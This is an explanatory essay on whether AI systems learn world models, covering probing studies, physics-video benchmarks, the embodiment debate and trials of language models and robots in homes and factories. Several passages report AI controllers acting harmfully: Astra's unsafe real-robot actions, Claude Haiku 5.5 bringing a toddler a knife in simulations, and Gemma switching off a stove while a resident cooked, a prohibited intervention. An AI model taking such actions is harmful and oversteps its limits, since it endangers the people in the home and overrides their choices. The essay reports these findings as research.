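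A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. So Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested how networks learn something new from a small amount of data. A network that understands gravity should need few examples to work out the force on a planet. The researchers trained a network with 109 million adjustable values on the orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly.

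Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further to predict the force between each planet and its sun. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/*r*<sup>2</sup>, where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. They looked for a formula that matched the network's answers in each of five samples of solar systems. The five formulas were all different and all nonsense, and three of them left out distance.

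The test was somewhat unfair to the network, because a planet's own mass hardly affects its path. Someone who sees only the path can't tell how heavy the planet is, so they can't calculate the force exactly. But that doesn't explain why distance was missing from the formulas.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar with Othello. Their networks' preferred moves were legal about 90% of the time. When one network had to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on its board often matched those on the real one. It had apparently learned little about the board beyond what it needed to choose a legal move.

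So a system can make accurate predictions without the model that a person would use to make them. This is a problem for Chen and colleagues' standard if the questions are too similar to one another. The result doesn't show that Astra lacks a world model, since these small networks had learned from a single kind of data, while a leading LLM has been trained on physics textbooks. *From Word to World* (2025) reports a more favourable result for LLMs. After training on how text-based environments respond to actions, they could keep consistent track of a situation over long sequences. How well this worked depended on how much of the environment the training had covered.

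### Physical reasoning from video

Babies look longer at events that seem impossible, such as a toy that vanishes behind a screen. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) adapts this idea for machines, using 1,416 short computer-generated videos. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path. If there is a brick in the way, the ball should change direction; otherwise, it should roll straight on. Each motion is possible in one setting and impossible in the other, so a system can't succeed just by learning which motions look odd.

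| | Accuracy on the main videos |
|---|---|
| People | 96.4% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 57.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best multimodal LLM tested | 55.6% |
| Guessing | 50% |

LeCun's approach did hardly better than the LLMs. An earlier version of V-JEPA had scored 98.3% on the original, simpler IntPhys test, but that success didn't carry over to more realistic scenes. The comparison favoured the machines, because Bordes and colleagues reported each model's best result from several runs. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not apply to current ones.

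V-JEPA can't label a video as possible or impossible, so researchers measure its "surprise", which is how far its predictions differ from what happens. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) points out that the surprise score for a whole video can rise because of a difference elsewhere in the scene, so a good score may not show that the model detected the impossible event.

### Whether intelligence needs a body

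AAAI's chapter on embodied AI argues that intelligence emerges as a body interacts with a real environment. Text leaves out common sense that everyone takes for granted, and watching video doesn't teach a system how to act. In Pearl's distinction between seeing and doing, a system that only observes usually learns correlations, while one with a body can test its ideas about causes by acting.

But the chapter also says that a body is sufficient for learning causal models but "not strictly necessary". This is a large concession, because if what matters is acting and seeing the result, a program can do that in a simulated world, or by changing a piece of software and running it again.

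In AAAI's survey, 75% of those who chose this theme said embodiment is important for the future of AI research (43% agreed and 32% strongly agreed). But only 20% thought robotics was essential for research on embodied AI. Respondents can also consider embodiment important for research without thinking that intelligence requires it.

Chen and colleagues reply that people would call an alien intelligent even if it had no body, and that nobody doubted Stephen Hawking's intelligence when he could barely move. The alien example shows that a body isn't part of what people mean by "intelligent", but because the alien is imaginary, it can't show whether such a mind could develop. Hawking had the use of his body until his early twenties, so his case shows that an intelligent person can remain intelligent after losing nearly all movement, but not that anyone could become intelligent without physical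 experience.

These replies answer the claim that intelligence requires a body by definition, but experiments are needed to find out whether machines can learn enough about the physical world without one.

### Language models controlling robots

LeCun told his Brown audience in April that language systems were "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". Five months later, researchers began connecting GPT-6 Astra to robots, and it performed much better than he had described. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a review of this work, says Astra ranked first among public entries on RoboDojo, a benchmark for handling objects, while other leading LLMs succeeded in fewer than 2% of trials. However, the researchers had to stop their real-robot trials because Astra's actions were unsafe.

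*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot team, 2026) found that Astra's performance varied widely between tasks. Astra reached the right place in 92% of trials when following spoken-style directions, and found the object it was looking for in 82%, though often after long detours. It struggled to coordinate a robot hand's fingers around an object. It was also so slow that 30 seconds of simulated walking took nearly three hours, because the simulation had to pause for about 40 seconds during each of 250 calls to the model.

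*VICTR* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a pilot study. Astra was already a capable planner, but systems built for robots carried out the movements better. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) had argued in May that models learned from text would be stronger on abstract and causal relations than on exact quantities and perception. The Astra results fit that argument better than they fit LeCun's remark.

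Other experiments compare a model's written answers with its actions. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first in writing and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always responded well in writing, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so the real-world rate would be lower.

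A system can therefore give correct answers in words without being able to reliably act on the same knowledge. Chen and colleagues could reply that Haiku knows knives are dangerous and simply failed to recognise what was in front of it. That may well be true, and plenty of people can explain how a bicycle stays upright without being able to ride one. But a system needs to recognise a knife before it can act on what it knows about knives. Written tests skip that step because somebody has already described the scene.

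### Robots in unfamiliar homes and workplaces

Factory robots often repeat the same movements, so an unfamiliar home is a better test of general understanding. *π0.5* (2025) describes a system trained on about 400 hours of household robot data, along with other robot recordings and material from the web. The system could put dishes in a sink and laundry in a basket in three real homes that were not in its training data.

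The robot's developers varied how many places it had learned from and tested it in mock homes. It generally performed better as the number of places rose from 3 to 104, and at 104 it did about as well as a version trained in the test homes. Leaving out the web data made the robot worse at handling unfamiliar kinds of object. This suggests that knowledge from text and pictures can help a machine act, though this one also needed robot data.

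The robotics company Figure ran a larger trial in September 2026. Its humanoid robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes they had never been in. They finished the whole task in 56% of attempts, compared with 9% for a version that hadn't first learned from recordings of human behaviour, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. These are the company's own figures, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that no independent researchers have reviewed them.

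Other systems do much worse when their surroundings change. In *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026), one system's success rate fell from 58% in familiar conditions to 24% when the robot, the workspace or the arrangement of objects was different. *HomeLoop* (2026) tested Gemma, an open model from Google, as the controller of a robot and household devices in simulated homes. Gemma passed 60.3% of tasks in the main house but only 42.0% of the same tasks in ten others. It also switched off the stove while a resident was cooking in seven of the eight homes where researchers tested this, but made no prohibited interventions of this kind in the main house.

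Robots' success rates depend heavily on the setting. Bug's *Humanoidni roboti ne uspijevaju dovršiti skoro 90 posto kućanskih zadataka*, a Croatian account of Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reports that the best systems succeeded at nearly 90% of tasks on RLBench, a fairly simple simulation, but at only 12.4% on BEHAVIOR-1K, a more realistic set of 1,000 household tasks.

Steady conditions help robots even with work that is hard for people. In a ten-month pilot at a BMW plant, a Figure robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, roughly one every 50 seconds. BMW put up extra safety barriers and partitions for it. The pilot shows that a robot can do useful work for long periods, but not that it could cope with a different factory.

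Poor hands and cameras could explain some of the failures in homes. 1X, another robotics company, offers buyers of its NEO home robot remote help from a human expert with unfamiliar or complicated tasks. If those experts can do the chores through the same cameras and hands, the robot's body is good enough for them and its control system falls short.
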